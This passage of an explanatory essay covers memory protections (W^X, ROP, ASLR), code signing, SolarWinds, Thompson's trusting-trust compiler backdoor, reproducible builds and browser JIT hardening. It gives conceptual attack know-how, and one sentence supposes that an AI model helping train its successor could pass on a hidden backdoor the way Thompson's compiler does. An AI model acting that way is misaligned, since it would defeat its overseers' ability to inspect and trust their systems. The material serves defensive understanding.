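OpenBSD's original rule was even weaker than the weak rule in the table. De Raadt explained in *Re: Buffer overflow prevention*, an August 2003 post to the security mailing list Bugtraq, that writable pages were not executable by default "until some process asks for something that has both write and execute permission". The system then granted the request.

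Replying in the same thread, a PaX developer who wrote as pageexec (2003) objected that this weakened the protection of every program for the sake of perhaps 0.1% of them. He said the few programs that needed to generate code, such as Java, could be explicitly exempted, and the strong rule could apply to everything else, including the software that accepts connections from the internet. He also pointed out that an attacker could use the program's existing code to request the permission change and switch the protection off.

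De Raadt's case was mostly about compatibility. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Mandatory W^X in userland*, a page on a website that is highly critical of OpenBSD, he had argued in April 2003 that PaX's restriction broke POSIX, the common standard for Unix systems. On Bugtraq, de Raadt contrasted the two projects' methods. PaX changed almost nothing but the kernel, and tried to protect existing Linux programs as they were. OpenBSD changed the whole system, including the tools that build programs, so that the programs themselves would be better arranged. grsecurity, a project closely tied to PaX, answered that OpenBSD's approach also broke some programs and gave users no way to exempt them individually, while PaX could do so with a single command. (The two sides spent at least as much energy on whether OpenBSD had taken the idea from PaX. De Raadt insisted that his developers had not known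 of it.)

PaX had the stronger argument about security. In 1999, four years before the exchange, a researcher named McDonald had demonstrated an attack of the kind pageexec described. But OpenBSD's version protected all its users as soon as they installed the system. When one of them asked how it would affect installing and running software, de Raadt answered, "Zero. It's invisible." If many people switch off a strong rule, it may protect fewer programs than a weaker one that nobody notices.

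OpenBSD later moved part of the way towards PaX. Since version 6.0, released in September 2016 (OpenBSD, 2016), it has enforced the weak rule by default. A program may break the rule only if its file carries a mark requesting an exemption and is on a filesystem, a separately managed part of the disk, that permits such programs. The person who builds a program can therefore request an exemption, but whoever runs the machine can refuse it. However, the installer by default gave permission to all of /usr/local, where added software goes, because too many programs there still broke the rule. Programs could also still write a page and then make it executable, and isopenbsdsecu.re gives a short example.

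Standard Linux is more permissive. According to the Linux man-pages' *mprotect(2)*, a program may change the permissions of almost any of its own memory, and may even make its existing code writable.

Microsoft applied the strong rule to its Edge browser in 2017 with Arbitrary Code Guard. Under the guard, existing code pages cannot become writable, and the processes that handle web pages cannot create new code pages unless the code is signed (Microsoft, 2017). A companion feature checks the signatures of libraries loaded from disk, which closes most of the file route that PaX left open. Browsers depend on just-in-time compilers, which generate instructions while a program runs, so Microsoft moved Edge's compiler into a separate process. The Register's *Wanna break Microsoft's Edge browser?* (2018) reported that a Google researcher had found a way past the guard through that arrangement. From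 the start, the guard ran only on 64-bit desktop machines with compatible graphics software, and Edge turned it off when the user had certain extensions, such as tools for typing in some languages.

### Attacks that add no instructions

Solar Designer described the simplest form of code reuse in 1997. It is known as return-into-libc, after libc, the standard C library that nearly every Unix program loads. The attacker's input contains addresses and numbers but no instructions. It replaces a return address with the address of a library function, such as one that starts another program, and supplies the values the function expects. W^X does not stop the attack because every instruction that runs is on a page the operating system made executable.

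In 2007, Shacham showed that an attacker who only reuses existing code can carry out any computation that injected code could. Many defenders had thought code reuse was a much smaller threat, because an attacker could call one function after another but apparently could not make the sequence branch or repeat. Library maintainers might also have been able to remove the most dangerous functions. Shacham's attack avoids both limits by linking together fragments of existing code, each only two or three instructions long, instead of calling functions. He found enough fragments in one version of libc to load and store data, do arithmetic, branch, loop and call the operating system.

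The fragments are hard to remove because many of them are there by accident. Instructions on x86 processors vary in length and follow one another without gaps, which Shacham compares to English printed without spaces. A reader who starts at the wrong letter can find "dress" in "address", or "head" in "the address". Similarly, a processor that starts in the middle of one instruction will often find a different, valid one.

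The same attack works on processors other than x86. *Return-Oriented Programming*, by Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, demonstrated it on Sun's SPARC processors, where all instructions have the same length and a program cannot start in the middle of one. Other researchers extended it to several more processor families, including the Arm processors in phones. Some defenders then tried to recognise the attack by its unusual number of return instructions. *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns*, by Checkoway, Davi and colleagues, defeated that defence by using other instructions that have the same effect.

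According to Roemer and colleagues, the 2007 result mattered in practice only on machines that never let a running program make a page executable, such as the iPhone and a voting machine. On an ordinary computer of the time, an attacker did not need to build a whole program from fragments of existing code. McDonald had shown that an attacker could reuse a small amount of code to ask the operating system to make a page executable, then run ordinary injected code. The weak rule, which allowed such requests, therefore typically added one step to an attack, while the strong rule, which refused them, forced attackers to do all their work with existing code, which is harder but, as Shacham proved, possible.

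Other attacks change only a program's data, and the program still runs its own instructions in the intended order. For example, a program might store a 1 if the current user is an administrator and a 0 if not. An attacker who can overwrite that number gains an administrator's powers, although the program writes only to writable pages. PaX listed this as the third of three levels of attack, after injecting new code and running existing code out of order. It acknowledged that its defences would not stop such an attack if the attacker did not need to know any memory addresses. An AI model's weights are also data, so W^X does not restrict changes to them.

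PaX also answered the common complaint that attackers can get around a partial defence. Used alone, a ban on injected code can be evaded by reusing existing code, and a defence against code reuse can be evaded by injecting code, but neither objection applies to a system that has both defences.

### What happened to real attacks

Microsoft's figures show a large fall in attacks over a few years. Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* counts the serious flaws in its products that attackers are known to have exploited, limited to flaws that let an attacker run code from a distance. It groups them by when the first exploit appeared. (The 17 in the table comes from subtracting the other 2010 figures from the total.)

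| First known exploit | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Before Microsoft released a fix | 17 | 13 |
| Within 30 days after the fix | 42 | 6 |
| Later | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 70 | 20 |

Microsoft thinks that defences such as DEP and address randomisation, which hides where code is in memory, were a likely cause of the fall. It also mentions faster installation of updates and a growing market for unknown flaws to use in targeted attacks. The pattern in the table fits these other explanations fairly well. Faster updating would reduce the numbers in the second and third rows, where nearly all the fall occurred. In the first row, where no fix was available and the victim depended most on built-in defences, the number fell only from 17 to 13. DEP had also been available since 2004, six years before the fall began. The figures are consistent with DEP having made attacks harder, but they do not show how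 much of the fall it caused.

There is better evidence that the defences changed how attackers worked. Microsoft's *Software defense* (2013) reported that attackers had put increasing effort into getting around DEP and address randomisation, and had become more interested in bugs that gave them more flexibility. One such bug is the use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. In a news report that Vulners reproduces, Matt Miller of Microsoft said that the company had seen no exploits based on stack corruption in 2014, and that attackers had moved heavily into return-oriented programming, Shacham's technique. Miller credited better programming practices as well as the defences, but attackers would have had little reason to adopt such a laborious technique if ordinary injected code had still worked.

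Attackers also kept injecting code. In 2017, thirteen years after DEP, Microsoft explained the need for Arbitrary Code Guard by noting that most modern browser exploits still ended by creating executable pages and copying the attacker's code into them. Attackers commonly reused existing code to make this injection possible. The underlying bugs also remained. In PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, a report on a 2019 talk, Miller put memory errors at around 70% of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft had fixed over 12 years.

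### Defences against code reuse

An attacker who wants to reuse code has to know where it is. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which PaX introduced in 2001, puts a program's parts at different addresses each time it starts. A wrong guess will probably crash the program, so repeated guessing is easy to notice. The defence is stronger when there are more possible positions. Before Windows 8, an attacker had a 1 in 256 chance of guessing the position of a 64-bit library. Windows 8 reduced this to 1 in 524,288 for most 64-bit libraries.

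Attackers found two ways around ASLR that required no guessing. The first was to use older libraries that did not support randomisation, which Windows loaded at predictable addresses for compatibility. Microsoft found that real exploits increasingly relied on these libraries, and gave programs an option to force randomisation on every library that could be moved. The second was to find an additional bug that reveals an address. The randomisation that Roemer and colleagues describe moves each library as a single block, so one leaked address can reveal the position of everything in it. Microsoft expected attackers to depend increasingly on such leaks.

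Control-flow integrity restricts where a program may jump. Added instructions check that each calculated destination is legitimate before the program jumps to it or calls it. Edge used a version of this, Control Flow Guard, for calls, and in 2017 Microsoft hoped to protect return addresses with a new feature of Intel's processors. Roemer and colleagues favoured this kind of defence because researchers can prove what it prevents. The proof covers only the order in which instructions run, so it does not rule out an attack that changes only the administrator number in the earlier example.

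OpenBSD has added several restrictions of its own, including mimmutable, a system call that permanently fixes the permissions of chosen pages (De Raadt, 2022, *More on mimmutable*). OpenBSD applies it to most programs automatically. isopenbsdsecu.re's *mimmutable* calls it a partial copy of what PaX had done 21 years earlier, and argues that hardly any real attack had depended on changing the permissions of a library. The article accepts one good use, protecting the controls around a browser's just-in-time compiler, and notes that a Google engineer proposed a similar call for Linux in 2023. The criticism that the call is only partial seems fair, because it does not prevent a program from making other pages executable.

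OpenBSD also made code unreadable where the processor allowed it, so that an attacker who can read memory cannot search the code for useful fragments. This took ten people twelve weeks, much of it spent repairing programs that mixed data with their code. The kernel now also terminates a program that calls the operating system from an unexpected part of its memory. *Synthetic Memory Protections/syscall() "hardening"*, on isopenbsdsecu.re, objects that an attacker can reuse the calls already in the library, which PaX's strong rule would not prevent either. De Raadt accepts that there is no simple and complete solution to code reuse. He aims to make attacks take more work and fail more often, and in his 2023 talk he left the real-world effect as an open question for the coming years.

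## Code signing: running only code that a trusted party approved

Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a program so that a machine can check who approved it and whether it has changed since. Write-xor-execute has no such check on where a program's instructions come from, and even PaX's strong rule let a program load new ones from a file. Code signing also restricts self-modification, because a program that alters its own file no longer matches its signature.

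### Hash, sign, check

To sign a file, the signer first computes its hash, a short number that depends on every part of the file. The signer then uses a private key, which stays secret, to make a signature from the hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The summing program on the imaginary decimal machine can illustrate both the hash and the signature, though with numbers far too small to be secure. The hash is the remainder after dividing the sum of the program's nine instructions by 33. The instructions add up to 31,308, so the hash is 24. The signature uses RSA, a common method, with a private key of 7 and a public key of 3. It also keeps only the remainder after division by 33.

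1. The signer raises the hash to the power of the private key. 24⁷ leaves a remainder of 18, so the program goes out with 18 as its signature.
2. The receiving machine works out the hash for itself and gets 24.
3. It raises the signature to the power of the public key. 18³ is 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 24.
4. The two numbers match, so the machine runs the program.

After one pass of the loop, the program has changed ADD 100 to ADD 101. Its instructions now add up to 31,309 and its hash is 25, but the signature still gives 24, so a machine that checked this version would refuse it. The correct signature would be 31, and calculating that requires the private key. An attacker could work out this private key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method can split those in a practical amount of time.

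The toy hash is weak too, because adding 1 to one instruction and subtracting 1 from another leaves it unchanged. With a modern hash, finding two files that give the same result should be infeasible. Older hashes have failed at this. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras) mentions Flame, malware that exploited such a weakness in the MD5 hash to pass as a file from Windows Update.

Apple's devices make the same comparison but use separate hashes for many blocks of code and data, according to Apple's *Understanding the Code Signature*. A match identifies who controlled the code when it was signed and proves that nobody has modified it since. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) calls these properties source authentication and data integrity. A match does not prove that the code behaves well, because the check works the same way for harmless,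 faulty and malicious programs. It also works the same way for any other file, including an AI model's weights.

The machine also needs a way to confirm whose public key it is using. A company called a certification authority checks the signer's identity and issues a certificate, a small file that links the signer's name to a public key and carries the authority's own signature. The machine comes with a few trusted keys and accepts a certificate if a chain of signatures leads back to one of them. On Windows, many authorities can issue certificates, whereas on an iPhone every certificate comes from Apple. Kim and colleagues found 210 authorities behind the signatures on 38.6 million Windows programs, and any of them could issue a certificate in any publisher's name.

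### When a key leaks

A thief who copies a private key can make signatures that look exactly like the owner's. The authority can then revoke the certificate, either by adding it to a public list or by reporting it as revoked to machines that check its status.

Choosing a revocation date is difficult because programs outlive certificates. A certificate typically lasts one to three years, but customers may run a program for ten. Publishers therefore usually get a timestamp, which is a separate authority's signed record of when they signed the program. A timestamped program remains valid after its certificate expires, and also after the certificate is revoked if the timestamp is earlier than the revocation date.

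Suppose a thief steals a publisher's key and signs malware with it on 1 March, and the publisher finds out on 1 September. The authority can choose among three dates:

| Revocation date | Malware signed on 1 March | Publisher's programs from before March | Publisher's programs from March to August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | still valid | valid | valid |
| 1 March | invalid | valid | invalid |
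| Date of issue | invalid | invalid | invalid |

The second choice is the best one here, but it requires knowing when the thief first used the key. An authority made that choice after the 2010 discovery of Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Its makers had signed its driver software with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. The authority revoked the certificate of one of them, Realtek, as of the day someone had used it to sign the malware, which also invalidated genuine Realtek programs signed after that day.

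### Checking once or checking every page

A signature check at installation cannot detect later changes to the file. For example, Windows checks a signature when an installer asks for administrator rights, but a virus can later copy itself into the installed program. Publishers can guard against this by signing the installed program as well as the installer. Kim and colleagues looked at 25 million cases in which one program had installed or downloaded another. Both programs had signatures in only 11.8% of them.

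The iPhone keeps checking. According to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*, the system checks the signature of every executable page of memory as it loads the page. Apple's *TN3126*, a technical note, explains how this can work without hashing the whole program each time:

1. The signing tool splits the program into pages and hashes each one separately. The note's example program has 14 pages of 4,096 bytes.
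2. The tool puts the 14 hashes in a list called the code directory, and signs the directory.
3. When the program first needs a page, the kernel loads it from storage and hashes it.
4. The kernel compares the result with the hash in the directory, so a page that has changed since signing does not match.

The program can start before the kernel has checked all of it, and the kernel never has to check pages that the program doesn't use. The directory also contains hashes of non-code data, such as images and the list of the program's special permissions, so an app can't give itself an extra permission by editing that list. Macs are less strict than iPhones and don't always check pages as they load, but a developer can opt a program into the checks.

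### Why a signed program cannot rewrite itself

Suppose an iPhone app tries to replace one instruction in its own file. The hash of the page containing that instruction no longer matches the directory. If the app also replaces the hash in the directory, the directory no longer matches the signature. The app can't create a new signature because that requires the private key, which is on the developer's computer, not on the phone.

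The app can't get around this by changing the instruction in memory after the kernel has checked the page, because the strong form of write-xor-execute keeps executable pages from becoming writable. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* lists preventing self-modifying code among the purposes of mandatory signing. (Browsers' just-in-time compilers need special permission, because they have to create instructions that nobody has signed.)

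Every change to the app's instructions therefore needs new approval. The developer builds a new version, signs it and submits it to Apple, which reviews it before users can install it. Apple also verifies each developer's real-world identity before issuing a certificate, and says this deters malicious apps.

But signing covers only machine instructions and the files that ship with them. An app can contain an interpreter, a program that reads a script and carries out each line. The processor treats the script as data, so the app can download new scripts and change its behavior while all its pages still match their hashes. Signing cannot prevent this, so Apple restricts it with a written rule.

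### The App Store rule on downloaded code

Rule 2.5.2 of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* bars apps from downloading, installing or running "code which introduces or changes features or functionality". Educational apps have a limited exception if the user can view and edit all the code. The rule also covers iPhone apps distributed outside the App Store in the European Union and Japan. Apple's developer licence is looser about scripts, which an app may download as long as they don't change its primary purpose.

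Apple has enforced the rule unevenly. In 2017 it acted against tools such as Rollout, which developers used to push bug and security fixes directly to already approved apps without waiting for a review. The rule at that time forbade downloading any code, whether or not it changed a feature, as quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple begins strictly enforcing rule that prohibits iOS app updates*.

In 2026 the dispute was about apps for "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and an AI model writes it. These apps usually display the result inside the app itself. In March, MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) reported that Apple had blocked updates to two of them, Replit and Vibecode. Apple said it had no rule against vibe coding and cited guideline 2.5.2. It was reportedly close to approving Replit's update if the app opened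 generated programs in an external browser, and Vibecode's if the app stopped generating software for Apple devices.

A third app, Anything, had more trouble. It came out on the iPhone in November 2025, and Apple began blocking its updates in December. According to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026), the developers submitted a version that showed its previews in a web browser, which seems to be much the same change that Apple wanted from Replit. Apple blocked that version and removed the app on 26 March. Anything was back by 3 April, but Apple removed it again a few days later. In 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps after months-long fight*, the developers say they tried four technical fixes and that Apple rejected each one. They then moved app building off the phone and into the cloud, so that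 users could request an app by text message.

Replit released its first update in four months on 15 May. AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026) points out that neither Apple nor Replit explained whether Replit had changed its previews. *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* also raises the question of why Apple blocked only the updates if the apps had been breaking a longstanding rule all along.

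Apple has a good reason for the rule, since its review does little good if an app can become something else the next day. That reason is weaker for previews in a web window, where a generated program runs under much the same restrictions as an ordinary web page. Opening the program in a separate browser adds little protection for the phone, though it makes clear to the user that Apple hasn't reviewed the program. Apple also has a commercial interest in the rule, because these tools compete with Xcode, its own software for building apps. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive mattered.

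A developer can also change an app's behaviour after review without the app downloading any code, by including a feature that stays off until a server switches it on. The app's signature remains valid because its code hasn't changed. In October 2026 Apple added rule 2.5.19 against apps that behave one way during review and another way afterwards (Rijo, 2026, *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*). Apple's example was an app that hides its ability to make fake nude images of real people until it has been approved. Apple said its rules already banned hidden features.

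### Stolen and wrongly issued certificates

Some malware carries a valid signature in the name of a company that had nothing to do with it. In 2017, Kim and colleagues searched a large collection of antivirus reports for signed malware on Windows. They used strict criteria so that they could examine each case by hand, and found 189 pieces of malware with correct signatures, from 111 certificates. They traced most of the certificates to one of three causes:

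| How the malware got its signature | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Someone probably stole the publisher's private key | 72 |
| An authority issued the certificate to an impostor or a shell company | 27 |
| Malware infected the machine on which the developer built and signed programs | 3 |

Eight publishers confirmed to the researchers that their keys had been stolen, and five of them had not known until the researchers notified them. The earliest case dated from 2003, seven years before Stuxnet made the problem famous. Criminals could also buy certificates on an underground market. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) studied four of the leading sellers.

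Some antivirus products did not check signatures properly. Kim and colleagues made ten test files by copying signatures from other files onto five known pieces of ransomware. The signatures could not match because they belonged to different programs, but 34 antivirus products that had detected the unsigned ransomware failed to detect at least one of the test files.

Revocation worked poorly. Kim, Kwon and colleagues, in *The Broken Shield*, found that authorities often set the wrong date and that some machines went on trusting certificates after their revocation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, repeated the measurement with far more data, and the results were similar:

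| | Kim and colleagues, 2017 | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates used to sign malware | 111 | 11,797 |
| Revoked | 27 (24%) | 2,072 (18%) |
| Revocations with too late a date, among those checked | 7 of 27 (26%) | 322 of 1,354 (24%) |

The two groups collected their malware differently, so the fall from 24% to 18% may not mean that revocation got worse. But in both cases the authorities left at least three quarters of the certificates in force. Zhao and colleagues found 228,206 pieces of malware with signatures from public authorities, and 91,346 of them still passed Microsoft's signature check.

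An authority has to sign its list of revoked certificates, and Windows by default expects that signature to come from the same key that issued them. After that key's own certificate expires, some authorities destroy the key, as their security rules require, and can no longer add anything to the list. The signatures on timestamped malware still remain valid. Zhao and colleagues call certificates that can no longer be revoked for this reason "ghost certificates", and found that 3,789 of the 9,725 abused certificates still in force met the conditions.

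These figures show that a valid signature is weak evidence that the signer is honest when hundreds of authorities can vouch for a stranger. They do not show that signing is useless, because they count the attackers who got a signature and cannot count those who gave up or settled for unsigned malware that triggers a warning. They also come from Windows, which lets users run unsigned programs if they ignore the warnings.

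### SolarWinds and the infected build

In the SolarWinds breach of 2020, attackers tampered with the company's Orion program, which many large organisations used to monitor their networks. They did not need to steal a signing key or deceive a certificate authority, because they had got into the system that turned Orion's source code into a finished program. According to a January 2021 analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, they planted software on that system that waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with an altered version, and put the original back afterwards. The developers' own copy of the source code was not altered.

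Thales, which sells signing products, notes in a paper that SolarWinds then signed the result with its production key. The infected updates went out from March 2020, and SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers used the back door against a much smaller number, which the US government later put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

The signature correctly showed that the updates came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed them since SolarWinds signed them. Checking every page as it loaded would not have caught the back door, which was already in the program when the signing tool calculated the hashes. A review of the source code in the developers' own files would not have found it either.

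### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who co-created Unix, had described a more thorough version of this problem in 1984. In his Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", he argued that even someone who reads all of a program's source code and builds it themselves can end up with a back door.

The argument depends on the usual practice of writing a compiler in the language it compiles. The C compiler is a C program, so building a new version of it requires an existing one, and a compiler can therefore contain information that no longer appears in its source. Thompson's harmless example was the vertical tab, a character that C programs write as \v and that has the code 11. To add \v to the compiler, a programmer first has to write the number 11 in its source. Once the compiler built from that source is in use, the programmer can replace the 11 with \v, because the existing compiler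 already translates \v to 11. Each later compiler gets the 11 from the compiler that built it, although the number is no longer in the source.

The attack passes on a back door in the same way:

1. The attacker alters the compiler's source so that the compiler recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password to it. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this.
2. The attacker adds a second alteration, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations into the new compiler.
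3. The attacker builds this version once and installs it as the official compiler.
4. The attacker removes both alterations from the source, which is now clean.
5. Whenever anyone builds a new compiler from the clean source, the installed compiler puts both alterations back.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from code they did not create entirely themselves. He used a compiler as his example but noted that he could have used any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler or a loader. He credited the idea to an Air Force study of security in Multics, an earlier operating system. An AI model that helps train its successor raises a similar worry.

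The attack is harder to sustain than the five steps suggest, because the altered compiler has to recognise its own source after years of changes by other people, and a mistake may cause visible faults. But a cruder relative, Induc, has spread widely. This malware infects machines that have a compiler for the Delphi language and copies itself into the programs built there. The three certificates that Kim and colleagues traced to infected build machines had been used to sign programs containing Induc. In the data they used, Induc had reached 93,016 machines, only 180 of which had the compiler. From this they calculate that each infected compiler machine led to 517 infected machines. This figure is rough, because some of the infected programs may have come from compiler machines outside the data.

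### Building the program twice

The best-known answer to Thompson is diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler, a security researcher and not the Wheeler of EDSAC, set out in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral thesis. It uses a second, independent compiler to test the suspect one:

1. Build the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result contains different instructions from the suspect compiler, since a different compiler produced them, but it should do the same job.
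2. Use that result to build the same source again.
3. Compare the outcome with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden alteration, it and the compiler produced in the first step are two versions of the same program and should turn the same source into identical output. The compiler produced in the second step should therefore match the suspect compiler, provided the suspect was built from its own source. If the suspect compiler does contain a hidden alteration, the compiler from the second step will lack it and the two will differ. The second compiler doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it does not contain the same alteration. Wheeler used the method on real C compilers, and it detected a Lisp compiler that had been corrupted for the test.

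The method proves only that a compiler matches its source, so someone still has to read the source. It also requires a compiler that produces exactly the same output every time.

Reproducible builds apply the same kind of comparison to all software. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions can produce an identical copy of the program. Most builds used to be unreproducible for trivial reasons. For example, a build tool might store the date in the program or process files in whatever order the disk returned them. Projects such as the Tor Browser and Debian, a version of Linux, have spent years removing these differences.

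A reproducible build could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because a second build from the clean source on another machine would not have matched the signed update. Only someone with access to Orion's source, which was not public, could have made that second build. Reproducible builds alone do not detect the kind of compiler back door Thompson described, because if everyone uses the same altered compiler, every copy has the same back door and the copies all match.

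Many companies cannot or do not make their builds reproducible, and rely instead on provenance, a record of where a program came from and how it was built. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of standards for such records that Google proposed in 2021 and an industry foundation now maintains. Version 1.0 defines three levels for builds:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
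|---|---|---|
| 1 | The publisher supplies a record of how it built the program | against mistakes, such as building from the wrong source |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | against changes after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | against tampering during the build |

A customer's machine can then reject any update whose record doesn't name the expected source and build service, even if the publisher's signature is valid. This would have stopped an attacker who stole a signing key and built malware elsewhere. It offers less protection against an attack like the one on SolarWinds. Level 3 makes a build service harder to break into, but attackers who control the service can have it sign a false record, and only an independent build would reveal that the record is false.

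## Just-in-time compilers and how they are contained

A just-in-time (JIT) compiler turns a program into machine instructions while the program is running. These instructions are unsigned, and the strong form of write-xor-execute would block them. Every major web browser contains a JIT compiler anyway. Browser makers gave it exceptions to the memory rules, and attackers exploited those exceptions. The makers have therefore built other defences around the compiler or let users switch it off.

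### Why browsers compile at run time

A website sends its programs as JavaScript source text, and the browser has to start running them immediately. An interpreter can do that, but it is slow, partly because JavaScript programmers don't declare what kind of value a variable holds. For example, a plus sign adds numbers but joins text, so the interpreter has to check what kind of values it has been given every time it runs an addition.

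A compiler that worked in advance would have to include the same checks, since it could not know which values would turn up. A JIT compiler can wait until the program has run for a while and then generate instructions for the kinds of value that actually occur. Reiser's graphics software similarly generated only the drawing loop it needed. Norman (2021), in *Super Duper Secure Mode*, a post from Microsoft's browser security team, writes that JIT compilers arrived in browsers in 2008 and made JavaScript's speed comparable to that of C++. Sharma, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Mohabi*, give the speedup in Firefox as 3.5 to 7 times.

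### One function in Firefox

This JavaScript function adds up a list, like the summing loop on the imaginary decimal machine:

```
function total(list) {
  let sum = 0;
  for (let i = 0; i < list.length; i++) {
    sum = sum + list[i];
  }
  return sum;
}
```

If a page calls it thousands of times, Firefox's JavaScript engine, SpiderMonkey, treats it roughly as follows:

1. The engine translates the text into bytecode, a list of simple steps, and an interpreter carries them out. Most functions on the web stop here. De Mooij, in *W^X JIT-code enabled in Firefox*, notes that most have fewer than about ten calls or loop passes, too few to be worth compiling.
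2. After more calls, a fast, simple compiler turns the bytecode into machine instructions and puts them in the code cache, the memory that holds generated code. These instructions still work for any kind of value. The engine also records which kinds occur, in this case only numbers.
3. If the function stays busy, an optimising compiler produces a faster version for lists of numbers. It leaves out the check that i is within the list if it can prove that the check is unnecessary. A short test confirms that the input still fits the compiler's assumptions. The engine can switch to the faster version in the middle of a loop.
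4. The engine may patch the finished code. For example, it can write the result of a lookup, such as where a certain kind of object keeps one of its properties, directly into an instruction. When it moves an object in memory, it also has to correct the instructions that contain the old address.
5. One day the page passes the texts "7", "2" and "5" instead of the numbers. The test fails, and the engine drops back from the fast version to the interpreter, which joins the texts and returns "0725" instead of 14.

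Just-in-time compilers therefore write new instructions routinely. *RockJIT* (2014), a paper on securing these compilers, reports that Chrome's V8 engine installed new code about 50 times a second.

Leaving out the check in step 3 can also cause security flaws. If the compiler's proof is wrong, the generated code may read or write memory beyond the end of the list. *The V8 Sandbox* explains why rewriting the compiler in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not solve this. Rust would prevent memory errors in the compiler itself, but the compiler's mistake here is a logic error, and the memory error happens later, when the generated code runs.

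### Code that is always writable

The first browser JIT compilers kept the code cache both writable and executable at all times. An attacker who found a bug that let them write to a chosen address could replace a compiled function with their own instructions and have the web page call it. This is ordinary code injection, which write-xor-execute was meant to prevent.

Song, Zhang and colleagues knew of only one real attack of this kind, against Chrome on phones, when they wrote *Exploiting and Protecting Dynamic Code Generation* (2015). They thought such attacks were rare because attackers had a convenient alternative, reusing existing code to make a memory page holding their own code executable. Defences against code reuse make that alternative harder, so a writable code cache becomes more valuable to attackers.

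### Switching a page back and forth

The obvious remedy is the weak form of write-xor-execute, in which the engine has the operating system switch a page of generated code from executable to writable before each change and back afterwards.

Each switch takes time because the operating system has to alter its page tables and usually also has to make other processor cores discard their stored copies of the entries, according to a lecture from the Technical University of Munich. But when de Mooij turned switching on in Firefox, he measured a slowdown of less than 1% on two sets of speed tests, Kraken and Octane. On SunSpider, an older set where most tests finish in a few milliseconds, the slowdown was under 3% on Windows and Linux and under 4% on Macs. He thought the slowdown was small partly because Firefox never compiled most functions and partly because its simpler compiler could store most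 new lookups without changing existing instructions. Firefox shipped switching in version 46 in 2016.

Switching has a weakness in programs with several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side and share memory. Page permissions normally apply to the whole program, so while the compiler is writing code for one thread, every other thread can write to the same page. A website can start extra threads, so an attacker can have one thread keep the compiler busy while another waits for the page to become writable.

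Song and colleagues tested how practical this was. V8 did not switch permissions at the time, so they modified it to make each page writable only for as long as a write required. The page stayed writable for about 43 microseconds on average. Two threads needed about 23 microseconds to synchronise, so the attacking thread had enough time. The operating system also tended to pause the compiling thread during permission changes, which kept the page writable for longer. The attack succeeded in 91 of 100 attempts on Chrome.

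In 2023, Mozilla gave up switching in the Firefox processes that handle web pages, except on Apple's own chips. From version 116, generated code in those processes stayed writable. De Mooij, writing as jandem, reported in *Consider disabling code memory protection in the content process* that switching added "a fair amount of overhead" on page loading and on Speedometer 3, a newer speed test. V8 had recently abandoned a similar mechanism to improve speed and because there were known ways around it.

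Mozilla's developers removed the protection, restored it after some crashes and then removed it again, which gave them a fairly clean measurement of its effect. On one test, which measures how quickly a Reddit page fills the screen, the time rose from about 310 to 329 milliseconds when the protection was restored and fell from 330 to 312 when it was removed again. The difference is around 6%, but it was recorded by alerts that pick out tests with noticeable changes, so the average page probably gained less.

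The decision is understandable, since a similar protection had failed in nine attempts out of ten. But it also removed a safeguard against ordinary bugs. De Mooij had wanted write-protected code partly because a stray write would then crash the browser immediately instead of damaging its instructions. Chrome has the same risk on Windows, where generated code was still writable and executable at the same time in version 148, according to security researcher Alisa Esage's survey of its defences (2026).

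### Two addresses for one page

An operating system can also make the same physical memory appear at two addresses with different permissions:

| Address in the program | Physical page | Write | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 7 | no | yes |
| 90,000 | 7 | yes | no |

The compiler writes new instructions through address 90,000, and the processor runs them from address 40,000. Neither page-table entry breaks write-xor-execute, and the engine saves time by not switching permissions. However, an attacker who learns the writable address can write to it at any moment, without having to win a race.

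Gallucci's *Executable-Only (XO) memory protections* describes Bulletproof JIT, a scheme that Apple introduced in its browser engine, WebKit, in 2016 to try to keep the writable address of JIT-compiled code secret. A small function contained the address and copied new code to it. The program could execute the page holding this function but not read it, so an attacker who could read the rest of memory still could not look up the address. Apple later reinforced the scheme with features in its processors.

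Firefox's developers had patches for a double mapping in 2010 but never adopted them. De Mooij thought the method was safe only if the writable copy was in a separate process, which would have complicated the engine and slowed it down with messages between the processes.

### Write permission for one thread

Apple's Mac chips can give write permission to one thread at a time. Gallucci explains in *Just-In-Time compilation and JIT memory regions* that a thread that wants to write to generated code gains write permission and loses execute permission, while every other thread can still run the code but not change it. That removes the race that Song and colleagues exploited. A comment in V8's source code describes the switch as fast and as achieving "real" W^X.

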